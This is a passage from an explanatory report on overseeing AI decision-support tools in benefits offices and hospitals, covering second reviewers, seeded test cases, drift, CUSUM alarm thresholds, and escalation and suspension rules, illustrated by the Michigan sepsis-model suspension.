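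A compromise is to review every case but spend longer on the doubtful ones. Reviewers could spend 13 minutes on each of the 300 doubtful cases and three minutes on each of the other 700, which also takes 100 hours. But a regulator may doubt that three minutes is enough for a meaningful review.

### A second reviewer for severe outcomes

If two reviewers each catch half of a tool's errors and make their mistakes independently, together they catch three-quarters. A second reviewer who sees the tool's recommendation and knows that a colleague has signed off on it is not independent. If that reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors the first one missed, the pair catches 55%. The second reviewer should therefore read the file before seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's opinion.

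Severity is a better guide than the tool's recommendation for deciding which cases need a second check. Under DBS (2015) guidance, a senior officer should agree to a finding of "no concerns" if the person referred was under 18 at the time of the behaviour. A similar rule could cover any referral a caseworker wants to close after reading an AI summary. In the benefits office, if 200 of the 1,000 weekly recommendations are to investigate, a second six-minute check on each of those 200 would take 20 hours a week.

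The best-known test of allocating second reviews comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest scores. Radiologists in that group did 44% less reading and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. They also saw the AI's marks on suspicious images, so the trial cannot show how much of the result came from the allocation of second readers.

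### What to show reviewers and what to ask them

Reviewers need an explanation that they can check against something the system did not produce. The Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes how its staff assistant cites a particular page of the source. Page references make claims faster to check, but citations do not reveal what a summary left out, and they misled some doctors in the dermatology study.

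A list of what the system did not use would help reviewers catch omissions. For a DBS referral, the list could name every document in the file and mark the pages that the summary does not cite and the photographs that the tool had to caption. A caseworker with limited time could check those first. The case-management system should produce the list, because a model that missed a document may also leave it off its own list.

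Many systems ask reviewers for a reason only when they override. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes two minutes of typing, a reviewer with six minutes per case saves a third of that time by agreeing. Asking for a reason either way removes this incentive and gives auditors something to examine, but reviewers may paste "agree, evidence supports recommendation" into every file. It is harder to answer a narrower question without looking at the file, such as which document settled the case and what it shows. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 1,000 cases a week add between five and six hours of work. The argument for this design rests on incentives, so a deployer that adopts it should compare catch rates with and without the question.

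### Staffing each stage

Suppose the benefits office cannot staff the 15-minute check described earlier and uses a six-minute check instead. The table is based on a full-time reviewer spending about 36 hours a week on cases, which is a high estimate because it leaves no time for training, meetings or leave.

| Stage | Applications a week | Reviewer hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 1,000 | None for the tool's output | None |
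| Small pilot | 1,000 | 100 | 3 |
| Limited use | 4,000 | 400 | 11 |
| Full use | 10,000 | 1,000 | 28 |

At half an hour a case, the expert's audit of 100 cases adds 50 hours a week at every stage, including the silent trial.

Even a small staff shortage creates a growing backlog. If 10,000 applications arrive each week and staff can review only 9,500, the backlog will reach 5,000 after ten weeks, and managers will have a strong reason to ask for faster reviews.

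Hiring solves only part of the problem, because the 25 newcomers may catch fewer errors than the three pilot reviewers, who may have volunteered because the project interested them. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of the tool's errors instead of 50%, and still overturn 5% of its correct recommendations. The final error rate would then be 12.5%, higher than the tool's own 10%. With 10,000 applications a week, 1,250 decisions would be wrong.

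The office should therefore add two conditions for moving to full use: it has trained the extra reviewers, and it has measured the catch rate again during limited use. It can also cap the number of cases per reviewer and send any excess through the old process.

### Why the override rate misleads

An override rate counts good and bad overrides together. Each row of this table shows a benefits office where reviewers override 95 of 1,000 recommendations.

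| Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | None | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 15% | 35% | 5% | 9.5% | 14% |

In the top row, review removes almost every error. The middle row shows the office from the earlier example, where review removes almost none. If the tool got worse and tired reviewers caught a smaller share of its errors, an office could move from the middle row to the bottom one with no change in its override rate.

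A high override rate can also be correct. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes a tool that searches benefit claimants' messages for signs that someone may come to harm. Only 15.3% of the messages it flags are risky, so a perfect reviewer would reject about 85% of its flags. The tool finds 79.7% of risky messages, so for every 1,000 risky messages it would catch 797 and miss 203, while flagging about 5,200 messages in total. Reviewers who see only flagged messages cannot find the 203 it missed, so an audit sample has to include messages that the tool did not flag.

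To interpret an override rate, the office needs an expert to judge some of the overrides and agreements. Checking overrides is quicker. If the expert re-examined 40 overrides without seeing what the tool or the reviewer had decided, all 40 would be correct in the top row and about 21 in the middle row. Checking agreements takes longer because most are right even when review is poor. In 200 agreements, the expert would expect to find one missed error in the top row and 11 in the middle row.

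When the AI and the human disagree, the expert should not assume that the human was right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the staff.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known wrong recommendation, which the deployer places in a reviewer's queue. Airport security does the same when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. An audit can also measure how often reviewers catch errors, but it is slow when errors are rare. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, an expert must re-examine about 5,000 cases to find 50 errors. Seeding 50 cases supplies that many errors immediately, and reviewing them takes five hours.

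The deployer should never attach a deliberately wrong recommendation to a real person's open case. It can do this instead:

1. Take closed cases whose right answer an expert has confirmed, and change the names and other details so that nobody can identify the person or recognise the file.
2. Copy the kinds of error that the audit has found, including omissions, in roughly the same proportions.
3. Give each case a marker that reviewers cannot see. The payment and letter systems must refuse to act on any case that carries it, and the office should test this block before it seeds anything.
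4. Reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides, or tries to contact the applicant.
5. Mix in some seeded cases with correct recommendations, so that reviewers do not learn to reject any file that looks slightly odd.

On a hospital ward, even a harmless false alert takes a nurse away from real patients, so hospitals should test the review step in simulation sessions or with old images in a separate list.

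Ten seeded cases a week would make up about 1% of the pilot's queue. Seeding many more would make errors unusually common, which might make reviewers more alert than in ordinary work.

The number of seeded cases determines how precise the result is. These are the approximate 95% intervals when reviewers catch half:

| Caught | Plausible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 25 of 50 | 37% to 63% |
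| 100 of 200 | 43% to 57% |

Fifty cases are enough to show that reviewers catch fewer than 80% of errors, but too few to show whether a new screen layout has raised the catch rate from 50% to 60%.

Fifty seeded cases are too few to rank individual reviewers. Suppose ten equally good reviewers each check five of them, and each reviewer catches half of all errors in the long run. There is more than a one-in-four chance that at least one reviewer will miss all five errors through bad luck, and it would be unfair for a manager to discipline that person.

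Staff should know before the tests begin that seeded cases exist, roughly how common they are and who will see individual results, though they need not know which cases are seeded. A dispute elsewhere in the DBS, over software that measures staff output in 20-minute intervals, shows how secrecy can damage trust. The PCS DBS Branch's *Members' Briefings* (2026) describes a survey in which 38% of union members said they had not known a new version of the software was coming, and 58% expected it to increase their stress. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer. When the DBS introduced the original version in 2019, it held focus groups, gave staff a three-month amnesty and drew up a code of practice for managers. A deployer could introduce seeded cases in the same way.

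### Review time, differences between reviewers and lost skill

Software can record how long a reviewer had a file open and which documents they looked at. A 20-second review of a 50-page file is good evidence that nobody read it, but a 20-minute review is much weaker evidence that someone did, because the reviewer may have been doing something else while the file was open. Review times also fall as people gain experience, so a drop matters most when the share of errors they catch drops too.

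Time targets can discourage checking. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tools' output, and the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, suggests these caseworkers may spend extra time checking it. A deployer that depends on human review should want some of that extra time, although the group presents it as a criticism of the tools' efficiency. The deployer should also promise not to use the time records to set individual targets, which is close to what the union asked of the DBS.

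Large differences between reviewers show that some of them are making mistakes. If the office assigns cases at random and one reviewer overrides 2% of 300 recommendations while another overrides 20%, chance cannot explain the difference. An expert then has to find out which reviewer is closer to right, and both may be wrong. Giving every reviewer the same 30 files shows more directly where they disagree.

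The office should also measure these differences before launch, because staff disagreed before they had AI. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, hotline workers without a standard way of using the data had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county presents these figures as a reason for introducing the tool, but they measure how far decisions departed from a measure of risk, and some workers may have had good reasons that the data did not contain. A tool can make reviewers more consistent simply because they all follow it, even when it is wrong.

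Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

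To check for this, the benefits office can ask each reviewer to decide 20 applications without the tool every three months, starting before launch. An expert then judges the same files. Ten reviewers produce 200 decisions per round, and if 90% are right, the true rate is plausibly between about 85% and 93%. That is precise enough to reveal a fall to 80%, but not to 88%.

These applicants lose nothing, because they get the process that everyone had before. Staff also keep some practice in working without the tool, which they will need if the office has to switch it off. The office should report results separately for staff who joined after launch, because they may never have learned to assess an application unaided, and comparing their scores with their own earlier ones would not show that gap.

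## Choosing what to monitor and setting alarm thresholds

A tool that passes its stage gate in the spring can be failing by autumn if the applicants, the benefit rules or the software have changed. The deployer therefore has to keep measuring after launch, and each measure needs an alarm threshold, the value at which someone must act. An alarm threshold is harder to choose than a gate's pass value because the deployer may check it every week for years, rather than once at the end of a stage.

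### Which measures give the earliest warning

In the hypothetical benefits office, a broken data feed could show up the same morning, while a rise in overpayments might take a year to appear.

| Measure | Example in the benefits office | Time to a warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures and missing data | Applications that reach the tool without an income figure | Hours | Errors on complete data |
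| Changes in cases | Share of applicants who are self-employed | Days | A change in what the same facts imply |
| Changes in outputs | Share of applications marked "investigate" | Days | Errors that cancel out in the total |
| Reviewer behaviour | Overrides and time per file | Days to weeks | Errors that reviewers accept |
| Audited errors | Recommendations the expert disagrees with | Weeks | Rare errors and small groups |
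| Outcomes | Overpayments found, appeals won | Months | Cases that nobody investigated |

The first three measures are fast because they cover every application and don't need an expert, but none of them shows whether the tool is right.

Counting missing values takes little effort and can catch serious faults. In Allegheny County, faulty queries returned zeros for families that did have a record, and a daily count of zeros might have exposed the problem early.

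Detecting inputs that a model was not meant to handle takes more work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to sort chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia", which may also give one of those labels to a knee X-ray. The researchers, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), trained a second model to reduce each image to a set of numbers. They measured how far those numbers were from those of ordinary chest X-rays and plotted the distance on a control chart, a graph with limits that normal variation should rarely cross.

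In a simulation with 100 images a day, the share of images that did not belong rose from at most 1% to 3–5%, and the chart detected the rise within two days. Simple statistics such as an image's average brightness had not been enough to tell chest X-rays from other scans. The test was fairly easy because the images that did not belong were of other types. A new model of X-ray machine would probably change the images less and take longer to detect.

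Changes in outputs can also show up quickly. Suppose the benefits tool normally marks 2,000 of 10,000 weekly applications (20%) "investigate". Chance alone would typically move that count by about 40, so a week with 2,200 is a clear signal. Real counts vary more because of holidays and month-ends, so the office should base its limits on several months of its own counts. A rise may also be harmless, for example if more applicants have undeclared income.

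Reviewers sometimes notice a problem before it shows up in any statistic. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a general framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists signals to watch in a clinical setting, including clusters of overrides, IT support tickets, near misses and the time staff take to deal with an output. Senior clinicians and safety teams would review these weekly or monthly, and after any incident, sudden shift or software update. A steady override rate proves little, as the earlier examples showed, but a sudden jump in one office is a reason to look at its files. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* warns that most current monitoring tracks only the algorithm's performance and neglects the people who use it.

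### Kinds of drift

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, divide drift into three kinds.

In covariate shift, the cases change but the same facts still lead to the same answer. A hospital might start to see older patients, or a laboratory might adopt a new test for heart damage whose results are not comparable with the old ones. In the benefits office, the share of self-employed applicants might double.

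In label shift, one answer becomes more common, while the cases with that answer look the same as before. Flu in winter is the standard example. A tool tuned to a 5% flu rate will miss some cases when the rate rises to 20%, even though each patient's symptoms are typical.

Concept drift occurs when the same facts come to require a different decision. For example, if the government raises the savings limit for benefit applicants, a tool trained under the old limit will keep recommending "investigate" for people who are now entitled. The applications and recommendations look the same as last month's, so the first three measures in the table stay flat. Reviewers who know the new rule will override the tool more often, and the expert's audit will find more errors.

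Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a change in the data first, then testing performance if the data has changed. This saves expert time if only the inputs have changed. But a test for concept drift needs correct answers for recent cases, so the office has to audit regularly even when the inputs look stable. The office will usually know the date of a rule change in advance, and can schedule extra audits for the weeks after it.

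### Why outcomes mislead once the tool is in use

The deployer cares about outcomes, but people act on the tool's output, and their actions change the outcomes or determine which ones anyone records.

Suppose a hospital's deterioration tool raises 100 alerts, and 40 of those patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond quickly and prevent 20 of these cases. Only 20 of the 100 alerts are then followed by deterioration, so the tool looks half as accurate as it is. If staff later start to ignore the alerts, the figure rises to 40, and the tool appears to improve because care has got worse.

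Retraining on these records can build the mistake into the tool. Dolin and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Extra care keeps some high-risk patients from returning, and the model then learns that patients like them are low-risk.

The benefits office never learns whether some of the tool's recommendations were correct. Suppose the tool recommends investigating 200 of 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 60 of them. It recommends paying the other 800 and is wrong about 40. Investigators discover the 60 mistakes, but nobody investigates an application that the office has paid, so the other 40 go undetected. If the wrong "pay" recommendations rose from 40 to 90, the tool's error rate would rise from 10% to 15%, but the investigation results would not change. Appeals would not help either, because people rarely appeal against a payment.

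### Auditing at random

The office's random audit can reveal these mistakes, because it also covers applications that the tool recommended paying. About 80 of the 100 weekly cases would be "pay" recommendations, and the expert would find about four mistakes among them before the change and nine afterwards.

Hospitals cannot know what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. An expert can instead read the record up to the moment of the alert and judge whether the patient needed attention. A hospital could also withhold a small random share of alerts, as Penda did for the clinicians in its silent group, but this is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help.

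Expert time is the main constraint. Dolin and colleagues discuss saving it by using a substitute outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These substitutes can become less reliable over time, so they also need occasional checks. Another way to save time is to send the expert the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. This can reveal a problem sooner, but the error rate in such a sample overstates the tool's overall error rate, so the office should keep these cases separate from the random audit.

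The audit can also drift. If a new expert is stricter than the last one, the tool appears to have got worse. To check for this, the office can mix a few unmarked old cases into each month's sample and compare the new judgements with the original ones.

### Four choices behind a threshold

To set an alarm threshold for audited errors, the office has to decide on:

- the baseline, which is the error rate when the tool is working normally (10% in this example)
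- the smallest deterioration that matters (a rise to 15%)
- how often it can tolerate a false alarm
- how long a detection delay it can accept.

The first two choices define what counts as a deterioration. Let *M*₀ be the tool's performance before launch, *M*₁ its performance now, and τ (tau) the largest fall the deployer will tolerate. Dolin and colleagues frame the test as a choice between two hypotheses:

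*H*₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ (any fall is within the margin)

*H*₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ (performance has fallen by more than the margin)

The deployer raises an alarm only if the data would be unlikely under *H*₀. Suppose the margin is two percentage points. The silent trial found 40 errors in 400 cases, and a recent month's audit found 68 in 400. Accuracy has fallen seven points, from 90% to 83%, which exceeds the margin by five points. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is 2.4 points. The excess is about 2.1 standard errors, and a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm requires 1.64, so the deployer raises the alarm.

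With 60 errors in the recent month, the excess would be three points, or 1.3 standard errors. The sample would be too small for the office to conclude either that performance had fallen by more than the margin or that the tool was fine.

A second test compares current performance with a fixed minimum, such as 85% accuracy, rather than the baseline. This protects against slow decline. If the office reset its baseline every quarter, the tool's error rate could rise by one point each quarter, from 10% to 18% in two years, without any quarter looking much worse than the last.

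Both tests assume that someone checks the data only once. According to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, deployers often automate their tests and run them every month or so. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% over 12 monthly tests and 93% over 52 weekly ones. Staff who have followed up several false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously.

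Sequential methods avoid this problem because they account for repeated checks. The user sets the average time between false alarms across the whole series, instead of the chance of a false alarm at each check.

### A cumulative-sum chart for the benefits office

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a sequential method that E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total that rises with each error and falls with each correct case. In the benefits office, the chart tests whether the tool's error rate is still 10% or has risen to 15%.

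An error is 1.5 times as likely at 15% as at 10%, so each audited error adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405. A correct case is slightly less likely at 15%, so each one adds ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise a long good spell would build up credit that could hide a later deterioration. If *S* is the total and *w* is the value for the latest case, then:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *w*ₙ), with an alarm when *S*ₙ ≥ *h*

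The total starts at zero and stays there if the first case is correct. An error then takes it to 0.405, two correct cases bring it down to 0.291, and another error takes it to 0.696. About seven correct cases cancel one error, so the total tends to fall when the error rate is below about 12.4% and to rise when it is above that.

The threshold *h* determines how often false alarms occur and how quickly the chart detects a real rise. Two approximate formulas give the average number of audits before an alarm, known as the average run length (ARL):

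ARL₀ ≈ (e^*h* − *h* − 1) / 0.0109, if the error rate is still 10%

ARL₁ ≈ (e^−*h* + *h* − 1) / 0.0122, if it has risen to 15%

The divisors are the average changes in *w* per audit, a fall of 0.0109 at a 10% error rate and a rise of 0.0122 at 15%. The table gives the results in weeks, assuming 100 audits a week.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a rise to 15% |
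|---|---|---|
| *h* = 3 | 1,480 audits (15 weeks) | 170 audits (1.7 weeks) |
| *h* = 5 | 13,100 audits (2.5 years) | 330 audits (3.3 weeks) |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about nine times rarer but doubles the delay. At full use, with 10,000 applications a week, a rise in the error rate to 15% produces 500 extra wrong recommendations a week. With the higher threshold, about 800 more of these occur before the alarm, although reviewers may catch some. An office that can investigate an alarm in an afternoon might reasonably choose 3, while one that has to suspend the tool each time might prefer 5.

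The formulas leave out how far the total jumps past the threshold, so the true times are somewhat longer. These times are also averages, so a false alarm can come in the first month. An office with a statistician should simulate its own chart before relying on it.

The number of audits limits how well the office can do on all four choices at once. If it accepts one false alarm every two years, *h* has to be about 4.8, and detection takes about three weeks. To cut that to one week, the expert would have to audit about 420 cases a week, which would take 210 hours at half an hour each. If the office instead wanted to catch a rise to 12%, it would have to recalculate the amounts to add and subtract, and detection would take about 11 weeks at 100 audits a week and the same false-alarm frequency.

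An error in the baseline can also cause false alarms. A silent trial with 40 errors in 400 cases is consistent with a true error rate of about 7% to 13%. If the true rate had been 12% all along, a chart designed for 10% with *h* = 3 would raise a false alarm about every 450 audits, or every four to five weeks. The office should therefore update the baseline as audits accumulate during the pilot, then freeze it and require the system owner's signature for any later change.

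A simple weekly limit is easier to explain to staff than a CUSUM, and with 100 audits a week it works almost as well. An alarm set at 18 or more errors in 100 would go off falsely about once in 100 weeks and would take about four weeks on average to detect a rise to 15%. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm frequency would take about three weeks. Zamzmi and colleagues found that limits on individual values are suited to detecting single unusual cases, and that CUSUM is better at detecting small changes that persist.

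### Small groups take longer

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, and its error rate rises from 10% to 28% while the rate for everyone else falls from 10% to 8%. The overall rate is still 10%, so a chart of all cases would show no change.

The office therefore needs a separate chart for the group. But only about ten of the 100 weekly audits cover the group's applications, so with *h* = 3, detecting a rise to 15% takes about 17 weeks instead of 1.7. At full use the group submits 1,000 applications a week, so about 850 extra wrong recommendations would accumulate over those 17 weeks.

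This is a strong reason to audit more of the group's applications. If the expert spent 20 hours a week checking another 40 of them, detection would take three to four weeks. False alarms on the group's chart would come about once every 30 weeks, up from once in nearly three years, and the office could raise *h* if that was too often. It should leave the 40 extra cases out of the overall error rate, or count them for less, because they would otherwise give the group several times its proper weight.

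CUSUM improves more on a weekly limit when there are few audits. With ten audits a week, a weekly limit that triggers an alarm at four or more errors would give a false alarm about once every 78 weeks and take about 20 weeks to detect a rise in the error rate to 15%. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm frequency would take about 13 weeks.

When samples are small, an audit that finds no significant difference between groups may also have had too little data to detect one. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested methods for auditing medical risk models on simulated patients. Their audit found no significant difference between age groups for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had so few positive cases that the audit could reliably detect only a gap in error rates of at least about 33 percentage points, and the gap in the data was 11 points. They recommend reporting the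 smallest detectable difference next to every result.

The benefits office can do the same. After 13 weeks it would have audited about 130 applications from the group and 1,170 from everyone else. With error rates around 10%, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A quarterly report that says "no significant difference between groups" should include that eight-point figure.

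The type of error to compare depends on the decision. For a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Roy and colleagues give missed cases the highest priority because each hour of delay in treatment can lead to deaths. For a tool that predicts the risk of death to help doctors talk with families, Roy and colleagues would first check whether the stated probabilities are accurate for each group. For the benefits tool, the office might keep one chart for wrong "investigate" recommendations, which burden people who are entitled to benefits, and another for wrong "pay" recommendations.

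### Why a threshold may not transfer

Roy and colleagues also tested how the threshold affects a CUSUM chart used to detect a widening gap between groups. They simulated 48 hospital datasets, covering 16 diseases in three randomly generated populations. In batches of 1,200 patients, the chart tracked the difference in error rates between those with public or no insurance and those with commercial insurance. Partway through each run, the researchers made the model miss more ill patients in the first group. They set the threshold at four, six or eight times the normal variation in the gap.

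| Threshold | Changes detected (of 48) | False alarms | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 | 59 | 1,800 patients |
| 6 times | 40 | 27 | 3,000 patients |
| 8 times | 38 | 11 | 3,400 patients |

The highest threshold produces 48 fewer false alarms than the lowest and misses only three more changes. But the average delay leaves out changes that the chart never detected, so it makes high thresholds look better than they are.

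The averages also hide large differences between the three populations. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. In the second population, the gap between groups varied a lot even before the change, so the rule set a higher threshold, which made the change harder to detect.

These simulations cannot show how often such a chart would fail in a real hospital, but they are a good reason not to copy a threshold from a provider or another site. A hospital whose baseline varies more than the provider's test data could miss a real deterioration, and one whose baseline is lower or less stable could have constant false alarms. Each deployer should use its own data to set a threshold that meets a false-alarm frequency chosen in advance, and recalculate it when the population changes.

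### Many monitors at once

False alarms multiply when a deployer monitors several things. Suppose the benefits office tracks four measures in each of five districts, and each of the 20 monitors has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week. If the monitors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

The office would have a false alarm in about one week out of five or six. In practice, monitors that share a data feed tend to go off together, so fewer weeks would have false alarms, but each of those weeks would have more.

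To limit false alarms to one a year across all 20 monitors, the office would have to set each monitor to give only one false alarm in 20 years. For the CUSUM of audited errors, that means raising *h* to about 7, and it would then take about five weeks to detect a rise to 15%. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that instead control the share of alarms that are false, which usually delays detection less.

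It also helps to have fewer monitors that require a formal response. The office might allow four to trigger a decision about restricting the tool: missing data, the overall error rate, the group's error rate and serious incidents. An analyst could check the others each month for patterns, without an alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to specific corrective steps. A measure with no planned response is a good candidate for removal.

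### How much monitoring happens now

Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from a review by Muralidharan and colleagues, published in October 2024, of the public approval documents for 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. They found that 62 of the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after sale.

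A provider may have a monitoring plan that its public document does not mention, so the figure is a better measure of disclosure than of practice. The figure is also old. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, of which 977 date from 2023 or later.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how the provider may modify the device later. A provider can have such a plan without tracking how well the device works in each hospital. In its 2025 draft guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA tells manufacturers that they "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". A deployer can ask for that plan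 before buying and check whether it covers the deployer's site.

Hospitals report more monitoring than the providers' documents suggest. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% monitored it after launch, 82% checked its accuracy and 74% checked it for bias, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025). But ASTP found that fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models, so a hospital that monitors one model out of ten may be counted in the 79%.

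## Escalating a problem and suspending the system

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it in time. If the benefits tool's error rate has risen from 10% to 15% at full use, the tool makes 500 extra wrong recommendations every week that managers spend discussing the alarm. The office therefore needs to decide in advance who must act, how quickly, and what happens to open cases in the meantime.

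### Writing an escalation rule

An escalation rule specifies the trigger, the person to tell, the time limit, the interim action, the evidence to keep, and the person who may restart the system. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks benefit claims for review. The department's most senior official said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. That commitment is much looser than an escalation rule, because nobody outside the department could check it against a measure or a deadline. The DWP may have stricter internal rules.

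The invented benefits office could use four levels, based on how severe the harm is, whether the office can undo it, and how many people it affects. The numbers are illustrative.

| Level | Trigger | Whom to tell, and how soon | Interim action | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One error that the office can fully reverse | Team leader, the same day | Correct the case and log it | Nothing to restart |
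| 2 | An alarm for missing data or error rates, or the same error in three cases in a week | System owner, within one working day | Audit more cases; hide recommendations for the affected type of case, if known | System owner |
| 3 | A confirmed fault that affects 50 or more people, or a wrongly delayed payment that leaves someone unable to pay rent | System owner and head of benefits, within four hours | Suspend the tool wherever the fault occurs | System owner and auditing expert together, after a retest |
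| 4 | Grave and irreversible harm to one person, with a plausible link to the tool | System owner, head of benefits and chair of the oversight committee, within one hour | Suspend the tool everywhere | Oversight committee, after a retest and a written account of the cause |

Whoever finds the problem chooses the level, and picks the higher one if in doubt. The owner can lower it later with a written reason. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, adds the useful rule that a safeguard does not reduce the severity rating of the harm it is meant to prevent. Under this rule, the benefits office could not treat a possible eviction as minor just because a reviewer checks every case.

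Reversibility matters because repaying money does not undo the harm people suffered while they were without it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they could not pay the debts the system assigned to them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The state agency finalised a $20 million settlement in 2024. MiDAS was not a decision-support system, but human reviewers would have caused the same harm if they had approved the same accusations.

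From level 2 upwards, the office should save the tool's version and settings, the data it received, its output, what appeared on the reviewer's screen, and the decision. It should keep these records even if the owner lowers the level. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that US Customs and Border Protection reclassified one of its systems as not high-impact, gave no justification, and erased the risk-management entries it had already published.

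### Which triggers need statistics

A single wrong recommendation is almost no evidence that the tool has deteriorated, because at full use the tool makes about 1,000 wrong recommendations a week even when it is working normally. A trigger based on the error rate therefore needs a sample and a calibrated threshold.

When the harm is grave, such as an eviction, the office has to act on the first case it learns about, without waiting to estimate a rate. Suppose the tool contributes to an eviction once in every 50,000 applications. At full use that would happen about every five weeks, but an audit of 100 random cases a week would include such a case only about once in ten years.

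An incident should trigger a suspension only if it has a plausible link to the tool. Hospital patients sometimes die even when an alert works perfectly, so a hospital that suspended its system after every death would rarely be able to use it. A better trigger is a death after the alert was late, missing or wrong. A hospital should also count near misses, since the usual definition of a patient safety event includes anything with the potential to cause harm (Duke University, 2026).

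The office also does not need statistics to confirm a fault it can reproduce. If a reviewer enters the same file twice and the tool ignores the second page of the bank statement both times, that one file proves the fault exists. The office then only has to find out how many other files the fault affects.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

An early suspension, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, involved the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of developing sepsis within six hours, and the hospital had set it to raise an alert at a score of 6. Nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", according to Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

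The hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to switch the model off, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). It made the decision in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The accounts do not give the date of the nurses' first report, so it is unclear how quickly the committee responded.

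*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts that the model would have raised at that threshold in four health systems, including Michigan's. The figures below are daily totals for all 24 hospitals.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
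| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert gave an earlier warning than the number of alerts. Two weeks after the first case, the share had risen by about two-thirds, but the number of alerts was only about 13% above its earlier average, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients.

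The extra alerts may not have been wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, and they note that the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could also explain a higher share of alerts. The committee chair, Karandeep Singh, was an author of both papers.

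The suspension was still reasonable. Nurses had more alerts than they could handle, and many hospitals had designed their alert response for bacterial sepsis, so that response may not have suited COVID-19 patients. A hospital can therefore include a measure of workload, such as alerts per nurse per shift, among its triggers and act before anyone has measured the error rate.

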